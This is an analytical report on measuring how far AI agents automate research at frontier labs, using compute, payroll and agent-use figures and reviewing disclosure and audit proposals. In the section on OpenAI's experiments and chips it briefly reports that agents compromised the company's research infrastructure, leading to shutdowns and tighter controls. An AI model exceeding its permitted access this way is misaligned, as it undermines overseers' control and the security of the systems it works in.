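A company can pass all the tests for both automation and larger experiments in the same year, because agents that prepare experiments faster also create a need for more chips. OpenAI's published figures don't show how much its agents and its additional compute each contributed to the record number of experiments.

There may be no correct way to divide credit for growth in the number of experiments between agents and chips. Suppose a lab's researchers can set up 10,000 experiments a year and its chips can run 10,000 of the usual size. If agents double the number that researchers can set up, the extra experiments have no chips to run on. If the company doubles its chips instead, researchers still set up only 10,000, and the lab would probably use the spare capacity to make them larger. With both changes, the lab runs 20,000. The increase disappears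 without either one, so an analyst who credits each change with the growth that depends on it will account for 200% of the growth.

The chips that run the extra experiments still count as experiment compute, but this growth is more than ordinary scaling if the company could not have used those chips without agents.

The order of events is weak evidence of cause. If agent use rises in spring and experiments rise in summer, agents may have caused the increase. But companies plan large training runs and reserve chips for them months ahead, so a company that expects agents to fill its machines can order the chips first. More chips can also create work for agents, because someone has to prepare and monitor the additional jobs.

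A better test is to compare teams that get agents at different times. Suppose some get them in January and others in July, and all have the same number of chips per researcher. By June the early teams run 40% more experiments and the late teams 10% more. The 10% probably comes from factors that affected every team, which leaves about 30 percentage points for the agents. This works only if the teams were otherwise similar. Companies tend to give new tools first to the people keenest to use them, who might have run more experiments anyway. If the early teams also borrowed chips from the late ones, the late teams' loss would be mistaken for a gain from agents.

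### What a sudden limit would reveal

Automation and larger experiments normally increase compute use together, but an outage, a spending cap or a security restriction can separate their effects if it makes agents unavailable while the chips keep running. A company that relies on agents should soon start fewer new experiments. Its researchers would go back to writing code, and they might run fewer and larger experiments to keep the machines busy. A company whose compute use grew only through larger experiments would see little change.

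A chip shortage provides the reverse test. If the number of experiments falls in proportion to the supply of chips, chips were the limit. If it barely falls, the company had spare chips and was limited by the work of preparing experiments. When OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models in August, researchers moved most of the freed chips to other experiments within a week. This suggests that they had many experiments waiting and that chips were scarcer than the labor to prepare experiments, though agents may have helped build up that backlog.

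A lab could impose such limits on purpose. It could halve its teams' agents in some weeks, their chips in others and both in the rest, in random order, and count the experiments the teams complete.

| | Normal chips | Half the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Normal agents | 400 | 200 |
| Half the agents | 300 | 200 |

Halving the agents reduces the number of experiments the lab runs by 100 when it has its normal chips, but has no effect when chips are short. A company that tested its agents only during a chip shortage would conclude that they were useless, and if it tested them only with plenty of chips, it would overestimate what more agents could do in a shortage.

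Short limits on agent use can understate the agents' effect because researchers can use code that is already finished and postpone difficult jobs until the agents return. Long limits can overstate it because, as Chan and colleagues point out, people who do less hands-on work may lose their detailed knowledge of the systems. Suppose an experiment took a researcher two days to prepare before agents arrived and takes half a day with them. After a year of delegating, the same researcher may need three days without them. Taking the agents away would then make preparation six times slower, although introducing them made it only four times faster. The sixfold slowdown measures how much the lab now depends on its agents, which is more than it gained by introducing them.

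### Whether people are still needed in the supply chain

All of these tests cover only the company itself. The network-adjusted capital share, which Chan and colleagues take from a January 2026 essay by the economist Philip Trammell, also covers the company's suppliers and their suppliers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) defines it as the portion of a dollar spent on a product that ultimately pays for capital's contribution rather than labor's, across the whole supply chain.

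For any product i, the calculation is:

nᵢ = kᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × nⱼ

Here nᵢ is the network-adjusted share, kᵢ is the fraction of the price that goes to the producer's own capital, and aᵢⱼ is the fraction the producer pays to supplier j. The payment to each supplier splits in the same way, until all the money has gone to workers or owners of capital.

Suppose a lab spends $100 million on research, $20 million of it on staff and $80 million on rented compute, with no other costs.

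| Who receives the money | Total ($ million) | Wages | Own capital | Passed to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Cloud company | 80 | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Chipmaker | 40 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Makers of equipment and materials | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The lab's ordinary capital share is 80%. Adding up the columns gives $46 million for wages and $54 million for capital, so its network-adjusted share is 54%. If agents replace the whole research staff at the same cost, the lab pays $100 million for compute. Its ordinary share rises to 100%, but its network-adjusted share rises only to 67.5% because people still do much of the work at its suppliers. That figure can't go higher until those suppliers change, however the lab reorganizes its own research.

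Real figures show the same gap. In Patel's interview, Trammell said the network-adjusted share for US computers and electronics was very stable at about 50%. A share of 100% would mean that machines could produce more machines without human labor at any stage, and he said that in this sense nothing has yet been completely automated. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's July 2026 update found the share for electronics flat or slightly falling, while the ordinary capital share of the economy continued its long rise. The highest share in any industry was also flat, and below a peak from earlier in the century.

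The network-adjusted share is no better than the ordinary share for distinguishing automation from larger experiments. If the example lab keeps all its researchers and spends another $25 million on compute, its network-adjusted share rises from 54% to about 57%. Profits can also raise the share because they count as payments to capital. If the chipmaker adds $20 million to its price and the cloud company passes on the increase, the lab spends $120 million and its share rises to about 62%, even though the same people are doing the same work at every company in the chain.

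## What published figures show

MiniMax and Z.ai have published what they spend on staff and compute, but nothing about agents. OpenAI's September 2026 report describes its agents in detail but omits its research payroll and compute budget. Anthropic's prospectus includes some information on both spending and agents.

### MiniMax and Z.ai before agents spread

Epoch AI took its figures for the two Chinese companies from the documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last three rows are calculated from those amounts.

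| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| Staff, whole company | 48 | 72 |
| Research compute | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for customers | 38 | 9 |
| Everything else | 86 | 48 |
| Staff share, counting all staff | 25.3% | 28.2% |
| Staff share if three quarters of staff cost is research | 20.2% | 22.8% |
| Staff share if half of staff cost is research | 14.5% | 16.4% |

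The staff figures include salespeople and managers, so the true staff shares must be below 25.3% and 28.2%. The staff figures also include share awards. Z.ai's share could be even lower, because its compute figure omits research hardware that the company owns. If all $48 million of "everything else" were such hardware, Z.ai's share with all staff counted would fall from 28.2% to 23.8%.

In conventional US research, staff make up about 70% of spending. A staff share of 25% might therefore suggest that machines have replaced most of the researchers. To check this, an analyst has to split compute spending into final training runs, agents and everything else.

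Final training runs account for a small share of AI companies' compute spending. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending over a year with the estimated training cost of the models it released in a year that began one quarter later. They used this offset because a company pays for a model's research months before releasing it. Final runs cost about $32 million of $141 million at MiniMax, $27 million of $216 million at Z.ai and $480 million of $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024.

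MiniMax's share, 22.6%, is especially uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of its estimated training compute, and Denain and Wu could only narrow that model's cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be 12.2%, close to the other two companies'.

The yearly totals are also hard to reconcile with the shorter periods in the table. MiniMax's $141 million is meant to cover four quarters, but Epoch AI's other figure is $142 million for the last three alone. For Z.ai, subtracting the half-year from the year leaves only $33 million for the second half of 2024, which would mean research compute grew more than fivefold in six months. The two analyses probably counted costs or periods differently, so a trend built from both would be unreliable.

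The figures are still useful as rough percentages. Excluding the final runs, which produced the released models, raises the staff share in the table to about 30% at MiniMax and 31% at Z.ai. Even then, most of the research money went to compute.

Agents can't explain much of the rest. For them to account for five percentage points of MiniMax's budget for staff and research compute, the company would have had to spend $9.5 million on agent inference in nine months, equal to a fifth of its payroll. OpenAI, which makes its own coding agent, says that its median researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026. It also says that internal coding inference grew 100-fold as a share of research compute in the six months to July 2026. This sets a firmer limit, because a share can't exceed 100% and so must have started at 1% or less.

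If MiniMax and Z.ai had used 1% of their research compute for agents in 2025, their adjusted staff shares would be 26.0% and 29.0%, less than one percentage point above the recorded shares. Experiments and training therefore account for nearly all of the gap between these companies and conventional research. An AI lab can have a staff share of 25% before it automates anything, so only a later change from that level could be a sign of automation.

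### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI reported mid-August figures of more than $600 a day for the median researcher and more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile. These are list-price values, although Fortune described the $600 as computing costs.

In its report, OpenAI counts every member of its research organization as a "researcher," including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures leave out some agent use because the tools change faster than the company can track them.

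To calculate the staff share, an analyst would need the average, which depends heavily on the biggest users. The two published numbers, a median of $600 and a 90th percentile of $7,000, set only a minimum. The average would be lowest, at $940, if everyone below the median used nothing, the next 40% used exactly $600 and the top 10% used exactly $7,000. It could easily be several times higher. If use followed a lognormal distribution, a lopsided pattern common in incomes, the average would be about $3,800.

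By October the median had risen to $2,400. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts top researchers at $23,000 a day. The next table assumes that this figure is the 90th percentile, that a year has 250 working days, that prices are twice OpenAI's costs, and that each member of the ten-person example team cost $500,000 a year.

| | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median use per day | $600 | $2,400 |
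| 90th percentile | $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Lowest possible average | $940 | $3,260 |
| Average with a lognormal pattern | $3,800 | $11,400 |
| People's share of labor spending, lowest average | 81% | 55% |
| People's share of labor spending, lognormal pattern | 51% | 26% |

The last two rows show staff cost as a share of staff and agent costs combined, S ÷ (S + A). In October, people could have accounted for just over half of OpenAI's spending on research labor or about a quarter, depending on how much the top tenth used. Readers can't tell which from the median, but they could from a single total for the research organization. OpenAI's September report doesn't compare agent use with the cost of human labor, but its November report has a section on it.

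The growth in use is easier to establish than its level. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fitted trends to the researchers' use at list prices. The median rose from $600 to $2,400 in about two months, which is consistent with monthly doubling. Token counts, which don't depend on prices, also rose quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, a doubling every five or six weeks.

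The same study found a 13-fold increase in token use for the median employee in a legal role. Lawyers don't run training experiments, so the spread of agents alone can cause a large increase in token use. Because employees outside research also use tokens, OpenAI's total internal inference would overstate what its researchers use.

Agents' working time grew more slowly than spending. According to The Rundown AI, agents worked 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. In mid-August, they worked 3.1 for every workday of human labor. Their working time therefore rose by about 84%, while the median researcher's spending quadrupled. If the typical researcher's agent hours rose in line with the average, each hour cost about twice as much in October. Researchers may have moved to a more expensive model, or their agents may have used more tokens per hour. Either way, an analyst who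 looked only at spending would overstate the growth in hours.

### Whether OpenAI's agents took over existing work

OpenAI's most direct evidence that agents replaced human work, rather than just producing things nobody needed, comes from an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. New posts per day fell during 2026, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers were running more experiments at the time, which should have led to more requests for help. Troubleshooting by agents can explain the decline in a way that larger experiments can't.

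High-level planning accounted for very few of the agents' tokens. Token counts may understate such work, because a decision that takes a person a week can fit in a paragraph, while a routine program runs to thousands of lines. But interviews also suggest that agents did little of this work for at least one model. The Rundown AI reports that researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

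Agents also finished a larger share of delegated tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If attempts were independent, finishing one of the longer tasks would have taken almost eight attempts on average in March and about three in October.

Researchers also changed what they delegated, which could have a large effect on the overall success rate. Udinmwen gives a success rate of 79% for checks on training runs, but agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and checks rose from 30% to 60% of the total, the overall success rate would rise 16 points, from 41% to 57%, without any improvement in the agents. By comparison, OpenAI measured a 23-point rise for two-to-four-hour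 tasks.

A change in the mix probably doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI's September report, which covered January to July, also found rising success rates in several groups of tasks sorted by difficulty. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The excluded tasks probably include much of the open-ended research, where agents do worse. The September figures also count successes that needed human help, so they aren't directly comparable with the November series.

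Evidence from outside the labs is more limited. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex and had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for each contribution without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated work exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Codex is also a product, so work on its code may not be representative of research.

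OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for access to the best agents. The Rundown AI reports that the median answer was 40% of headcount for three months of access. In the ten-person example team, four people cost $500,000 over three months. Agents for the other six, at October's median use, would cost $900,000 at list prices, or $450,000 at cost if list prices are twice costs. On these assumptions, the team values its agents at slightly more than they cost the company. The two amounts may be close by luck, because the question was hypothetical and respondents don't pay for the agents or lose their colleagues.

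### OpenAI's experiments and chips

Experiments may also have grown larger as agents did more of the work. OpenAI published the trend in the number of experiments per active experimenter, but not in their size. If the same people ran 50% more experiments and total experiment compute tripled, the average experiment would have doubled in size. The September report doesn't give the growth in total experiment compute, so an outsider can't do this calculation with real figures.

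The summer's security restrictions give some information about the chips. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran isolated training environments. It then restored the service with tighter controls. Reinforcement learning fell sharply, and the company paused it for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Until August 6, most of the remaining runs on Astra-class models tested safety and security improvements.

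The shift to other models came after a second set of restrictions on August 7. The other models' chips increased by 17.2%, which made up 85% of Astra's 59.2% loss. Before the shift, OpenAI must therefore have had almost three times as many chips on the other models as on Astra, which had about a quarter of the total. Total use fell by only about 2%.

A change that stopped more than half of the work on OpenAI's most advanced models would not have shown up in its compute spending. The episode doesn't measure how much researchers depended on agents, because the restrictions applied to the models under training.

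Taken together, OpenAI's figures fit best with agents that took over troubleshooting and some coding and also helped researchers run more experiments.

### Compute and personnel in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, is the closest source to a full set of accounts from a leading US lab. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same period of 2025. The total covers both research and serving customers. It grew 4.3-fold, so staff costs would have had to grow as fast to keep the same ratio to compute spending.

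From press reports, Epoch AI estimated 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on research compute, $2.7 billion on compute for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Even if the entire $2.9 billion went to staff, they would account for only 41% of combined spending on staff and research compute. If half of it did, their share would be 26%, close to MiniMax's.

The prospectus provides a partial check on this estimate. If Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, including $4.4 billion by the end of September, it spent $2.4 billion in the last quarter, compared with an average of about $1.5 billion in each of the first three. That increase is plausible for a company growing this fast.

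Staff cost for 2026 is harder to estimate. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports a cost of more than $100,000 per employee per month, or more than $1.2 million a year, which probably includes share awards. This is an average for the whole company, so multiplying it by the number of researchers would give only a rough research payroll.

Anthropic published a comparison between its agents and its payroll. According to Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, the list-price value of the company's internal use of Claude grew more than 250-fold between January and September. In April, it exceeded that month's personnel expense, excluding share awards, for the first time. Anthropic used fixed prices, so price cuts don't distort the growth, though a move to more expensive models could still add to it.

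Claude's actual cost overtook full pay later than April. If use doubled every month, share awards were as large as all other pay, and list prices were twice costs, the crossing came in June, because including share awards and using actual costs each delay it by one month. The figure also covers the whole company, including sales and legal staff. If it includes generating synthetic data or scoring training attempts, part of it is experimental inference and replaces no one's work.

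### What steady growth would mean for September

The prospectus figures that Neely cites give a growth rate and one comparison with the payroll, but no dollar amount for September. If growth was steady, a 250-fold increase over eight months means that use doubled almost exactly every month, the same pace that Emberson found at OpenAI. September's use, five months after April's, would then be worth about 32 times as much. Since April's use was worth at least one month's payroll, September's would be worth at least 32 April payrolls.

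Compute spending limits how large internal use can be. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for short-term compute, about half of its compute expense, so the total was about $10 billion, or $3.3 billion a month. If April's payroll without share awards was $100 million and growth was steady, September's internal use would have been $3.2 billion at list prices, almost as much as the company spent on all its compute that month. If list prices were twice costs, internal use would have taken 47% of the month's compute spending. With a payroll of $200 million, it would have taken 95% and left almost nothing for customers.

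That can't have happened, but it doesn't rule out steady growth. The ratio of 2 may be wrong. If internal use takes more of the chips, fewer are left to produce the same revenue from customers, so each dollar of revenue must use less compute. The ratio of price to cost is then higher than it seemed. A better limit compares internal use directly with customers' use. Let V be the list-price value of internal use in a month and R the month's revenue:

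internal use's share of compute spending ≤ V ÷ (V + R)

The formula assumes that a dollar's worth of use at list prices costs the company the same whether the user is an employee or a customer. If Anthropic ran no experiments and every customer paid list price, the two sides would be equal. Experiments leave fewer chips for both groups, and discounts make customers' use worth more than R at list prices, so both reduce the share of internal use. Third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times compute expense, which makes R about $5.7 billion a month.

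The next table compares steady growth with a path on which use grew 50-fold by April and fivefold afterward. Both reach 250-fold by September and are compatible with the crossing in April.

| April payroll without share awards | September use, steady growth | Largest share of compute | September use, early growth | Largest share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1.6 billion | 22% | $0.25 billion | 4% |
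| $100 million | $3.2 billion | 35% | $0.5 billion | 8% |
| $200 million | $6.3 billion | 52% | $1 billion | 15% |
| $300 million | $9.5 billion | 62% | $1.5 billion | 21% |

Internal Claude use could thus have been a minor expense in September or one of the company's largest. The limit depends on the payroll, but more on the timing of the growth. With a payroll of $100 million, it is 8% on one growth path and 35% on the other. If Anthropic published the dollar value for September, the uncertainty about timing would disappear.

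Even at the high figures in the table, internal use accounts for only a minority of the growth in compute spending. When use doubles every month, about half of the nine-month total falls in September. With steady growth and a payroll of $300 million, internal use would have cost at most about $4.2 billion from January to September, assuming that its cost per dollar of list price stayed the same. Anthropic's compute expense rose by $14.4 billion from a year earlier, so at least 70% of the increase went to something else, such as customers, experiments or training runs. With a payroll of $100 million, that share rises to at least 84%.

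### What changed in the work at Anthropic

The prospectus puts a value on the agents' work but doesn't describe what the agents replaced. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines this using company records. By August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. That ratio covers all of Anthropic, while OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 for the same month covers only its research organization. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show which company had automated more research.

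Anthropic has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions, as one would expect if agents did some of the work that juniors used to do. Output per person also rose, with employees producing more code, sales staff closing more deals, and the company processing more contracts. Larger experiments couldn't have caused the gains in sales and contracts, but greater demand for Claude could have made each sale easier, so agents aren't the only possible explanation for the sales gains.

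Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This rules out the hiring of more productive people as the explanation. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the tools from that of other changes in the same months, including changes in the models and the amount of compute.

Checking agents' work has become a large task. Even employees outside technical roles would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Some employees now build tools to make agents' work easier to follow, or monitor chains of agents. Hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise and implementation. This matches the pattern expected from automation.

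Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how much human working time they take, so it measures labor more closely than tokens or dollars do. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the estimate, so errors in its judgment of its own work could affect the result.

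Over the same six months, the list-price value of internal use would have grown about 63-fold, assuming steady growth. The share of work that Claude led grew at least 26-fold, and it can at most quadruple from its current level. Spending on agents has no such limit, so the two measures will diverge further if use keeps doubling.

METR examined whether all this had sped up Anthropic's research. In an assessment published on November 5, it found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but Anthropic's compute was also growing fast, and larger experiments could have had the same effect. The study had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how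 METR weighed the two explanations.

### Which tests each company's figures allow

The six tests need different records, and no company has published all of them.

| Test | MiniMax and Z.ai | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute by workload | Research and customers only | Growth in agent use, but no dollar total to set against it | Internal use against revenue and total compute, within wide limits |
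| 2. Type of internal inference | No | Agents' tokens by type of work, but not experimental inference | Not from the prospectus, which gives one figure for the whole company |
| 3. Number and size of experiments | No | Number per experimenter, but not size | Not from the prospectus |
| 4. People's work | No | Requests for help, interviews and a survey | Hiring, time spent checking and the portion of work Claude leads |
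| 5. Agents' results | No | Success rates, with a changing mix of tasks | Success on hard coding problems and METR's assessment |
| 6. Same figures without price, pay and size effects | No | Tokens and hours as well as dollars | Use at fixed prices |

A second year of accounts from MiniMax and Z.ai would show whether staff's share of their spending had changed, but the tests that could explain a change would still be impossible to run.

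The first test may be more feasible for Anthropic than the table suggests, because the company's separate measurements of its pace of development also cover how it allocates compute. The fourth and fifth tests give the clearest results for OpenAI. They support the view that agents took over existing work, and they don't depend on what an hour of chip time costs.

Unlike audited accounts, the OpenAI and Anthropic figures depend on each company's own choices about which activities to measure, how to define terms such as "researcher" and "lead", and which results to publish. Two labs with identical research could therefore report quite different amounts of automation.

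## What a company would need to record and report

An outsider could run five of the six tests with sixteen figures per quarter. The other test, on how people spend their time, needs surveys or time tracking.

### A quarterly table

The company and all the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented figures, in $ million unless stated | First quarter 2027 | First quarter 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers (full-time equivalent) | 400 | 400 |
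| Research staff cost without share awards | 60 | 64 |
| Research staff cost with share awards | 100 | 120 |
| Experiment compute | 300 | 360 |
| Final training runs (part of experiment compute) | 80 | 80 |
| Agent inference for research, at cost | 4 | 40 |
| Research inference of unclear type | 1 | 8 |
| Inference for customers | 400 | 600 |
| Inference for other departments | 2 | 20 |
| Idle capacity | 40 | 32 |
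| Total compute | 747 | 1,060 |
| Agent inference for research, at January 2027 list prices | 8 | 100 |
| Average cost of a chip-hour | $2.00 | $2.20 |
| Agent-hours | 50,000 | 800,000 |
| Experiments started | 8,000 | 14,000 |
| Hours people would have needed for the agents' finished jobs | 8,000 | 100,000 |

Ordinary accounts would show only that the recorded staff share fell from 24.7% to 22.7%. With the other lines, an analyst can calculate that the adjusted share rose from about 26% to between 30% and 32%, depending on how much of the unclear inference was agents' work. Agent inference grew from 1% to 6.7% of customer inference.

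Each researcher started 35 experiments instead of 20. Excluding the final runs, the average experiment cost $20,000, down from $27,500. Spending on experiments rose by 20%, but chip-hours rose by 9% because each chip-hour cost more. The company therefore ran many more experiments, most of them smaller, and agents probably helped prepare them.

Staff cost needs separate lines for share awards and other pay because share awards can change even when the work doesn't. Here they grew by 40%, while other pay rose by less than 7%. Idle capacity has its own line so that a change in how it is allocated isn't mistaken for a change in research. If the company had charged idle capacity to research in 2028, the recorded staff share would have been 21.4%.

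The last line is needed to interpret the agent-hours. If each researcher works 500 hours a quarter, then for every hour researchers worked in 2028, agents ran for four hours and finished jobs that would have taken people half an hour. That work cost $400 per human hour replaced, compared with $600 for an hour of a researcher's time.

### How to tag the jobs

The easiest label to record is the account that made the request. A company can give separate accounts to customers, to each department and to automated training pipelines. It can label each agent session with the name of the employee who started it, and label any job the agent launches with the session's number and a separate label for the job itself. In the earlier example, the $40 pipeline repair and the $20,000 training run would then be two linked entries.

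Accounts separate research from other uses, but one researcher's account can run both agents and experiments. To tell the two apart, the company needs the two classifiers that Chan and colleagues propose. One could classify cluster jobs by which program a job runs and whether it changes a model's weights. The other would classify agent logs by what the employee asked for and what the agent did.

OpenAI already sorts its researchers' agent tokens with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. These labels describe the subject of the work, so the company would need a second label to show whether the model was doing an employee's job or supplying output that the experiment needed anyway.

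Some sessions include both agent inference and experimental inference. Suppose an agent spends $30 of inference writing an evaluation, $60 running it on a model and $10 reading the results. If the company labels each model call separately, it records $40 of agent inference and $60 of experimental inference. If it labels the whole session by its largest part, it records $100 of experimental inference, and a lab where every session looked like this would report no agent inference. Calls that neither the classifier nor a reviewer can place belong in the "unclear" line, and rapid growth in that line is a reason to inspect the labels.

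Tagging costs doesn't require a definition of self-improving AI, which regulators may find hard to write. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and what would follow if the agent also ran experiments and chose the best results. In both cases, the table lists the agent's own inference on one line and the experiments on another.

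### What an auditor could check

Total compute is the easiest figure to verify, because it has to match supplier invoices, lease costs, depreciation and electricity bills. At $2.20 per chip-hour, $1,060 million pays for about 482 million chip-hours, or 220,000 chips running continuously for a quarter. An auditor can compare that number with the company's contracts and equipment records. The auditor can also check the staff lines against payroll records, and multiplying token counts by a dated price list should reproduce the list-price value.

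The auditor can check the labels by classifying a random sample of sessions by hand. If 5% of 500 sampled sessions are mislabeled, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%. The sample should favor expensive sessions, since a few of them may account for most of the cost. It is much harder to check how many hours people would have needed for the same work. The auditor could ask independent engineers for estimates, or have them do a few of the jobs without AI.

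OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with safety rules. Certified assessors would also periodically evaluate developers' measurements of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. They would use methods from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that several of the proposal's requirements, including comparable transparency reports, depend on steps that OpenAI leaves unstated. For the quarterly table, one such step would be agreeing on who counts as a researcher and whether the time an agent spends waiting for a training run counts toward agent-hours.

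A White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Safety auditors may have little experience with cost allocation, so checking the whole table would probably require financial auditors too.

### Who wants which figures

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting systems, possibly with industry-wide totals. They name the distribution of compute and the capital share as good candidates. Totals would protect companies less than they seem to, because there are so few frontier labs. If three companies report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two. A total can also hide changes at individual labs. If spending on agent inference doubles from $50 million to $100 million at one lab and halves from $100 million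 to $50 million at another, the total stays the same.

OpenAI said in its September report that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Its earlier blueprint would allow companies to redact trade secrets and security information. Neither document commits OpenAI to publishing its research payroll or compute budget.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes confidential quarterly filings to the federal government. The filings would center on auditable measures of automated AI research and cover the state of human oversight. Companies would report material changes within four business days. A table like the one above would suit this proposal.

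In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, ask companies to publish changes in research employment and AI use, along with compute by task. They would also like to know how much compute runs experiments designed by AI and how much runs experiments designed by people. They advise against requiring any of this by law and would limit mandatory public disclosure to risk management.

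Securities law is another way to require disclosure, and it has already led Anthropic to disclose more about its spending than any voluntary report had. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue that more information about AI should count as material, meaning important enough that companies must tell investors. This requirement would apply only to companies that sell securities to the public, and investors may care more about what agents cost than about whose work they do.

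### What the law asks about internal use

California's frontier AI act, SB 53, covers the internal use of models but not its cost. Its full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must cover their decisions to use a model extensively inside the company and the risk that a model will get around oversight there.

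They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company could therefore have agents do most of its research and still comply with the law without reporting the money, chip-hours or agent-hours used.

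The public can't read the summaries, because the act exempts them from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill required companies to disclose their internal-use risk assessments publicly, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exemption among the changes legislators made. The act prohibits materially misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so it usually wouldn't cover a misleading figure for agent spending.

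Fist and colleagues find that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated research. The federal government came closer in January 2024, when it used the Defense Production Act to privately collect information on AI development. It proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it.

Several bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate AI research. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, September 2026) describes a Senate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure duties.

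Hashim and colleagues call a draft of the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal so far. It would let CAISI require a set level of human oversight and limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow or what goes into developing its models. If CAISI limited the compute that agents may use for research, it would need something like the agent-inference line to enforce the limit. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

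### The case against disclosure

Companies have good reasons to keep some of these figures from competitors. Chan and colleagues rate compute by use as highly sensitive, because it reveals a company's resources and how productive its research is. They rate the capital share as moderately sensitive. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing the compute used to pre-train their models in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Competitors who saw a sudden rise in spending on final training runs in the invented table would expect a large new model.

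Publishing the figures a year late would reduce that problem. The company could also publish only the recorded and adjusted staff shares, without any dollar amounts. The difference between the two shares is the fraction of research spending on staff and compute that went to agents, which is 7.6 percentage points in 2028 if the unclear inference stays in compute. A growth rate alone is much less useful, as Anthropic's 250-fold increase showed.

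Fist and colleagues think the concerns about secrecy are manageable, since AI companies in the US and China probably already know much of the industry-level technical information. They think the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial sensitivity, except for some cutting-edge breakthroughs. They oppose a mandate, which would leave each company to decide whether to publish. A company that publishes alone gives its competitors information and gets none in return, which is one argument for requiring all companies to publish.

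Cost is a weaker objection for large labs. Chan and colleagues expect that these companies already track compute carefully and that the main difficulty is classifying its uses. A classifier could be inexpensive to run because it can read a finished log once, whereas the agent that produced the log reread its earlier work at every step. Audits and disputes over definitions would take staff time, which is a bigger burden for small developers, but a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would exempt most of them.

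### How a company could distort the figures

A company may want its agents to look important to investors or unimportant to regulators. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. The next table applies several distortions to the invented company's figures for the 2028 quarter. The unclear inference is counted as compute in every case.

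| What the company does | Recorded staff share | Adjusted staff share |
|---|---|---|
| Files everything correctly | 22.7% | 30.3% |
| Labels $20 million of agent inference as experiments | 22.7% | 26.5% |
| Charges $20 million of agent inference to customer service | 23.6% | 27.6% |
| Charges $100 million of customer inference to experiments | 19.1% | 25.5% |
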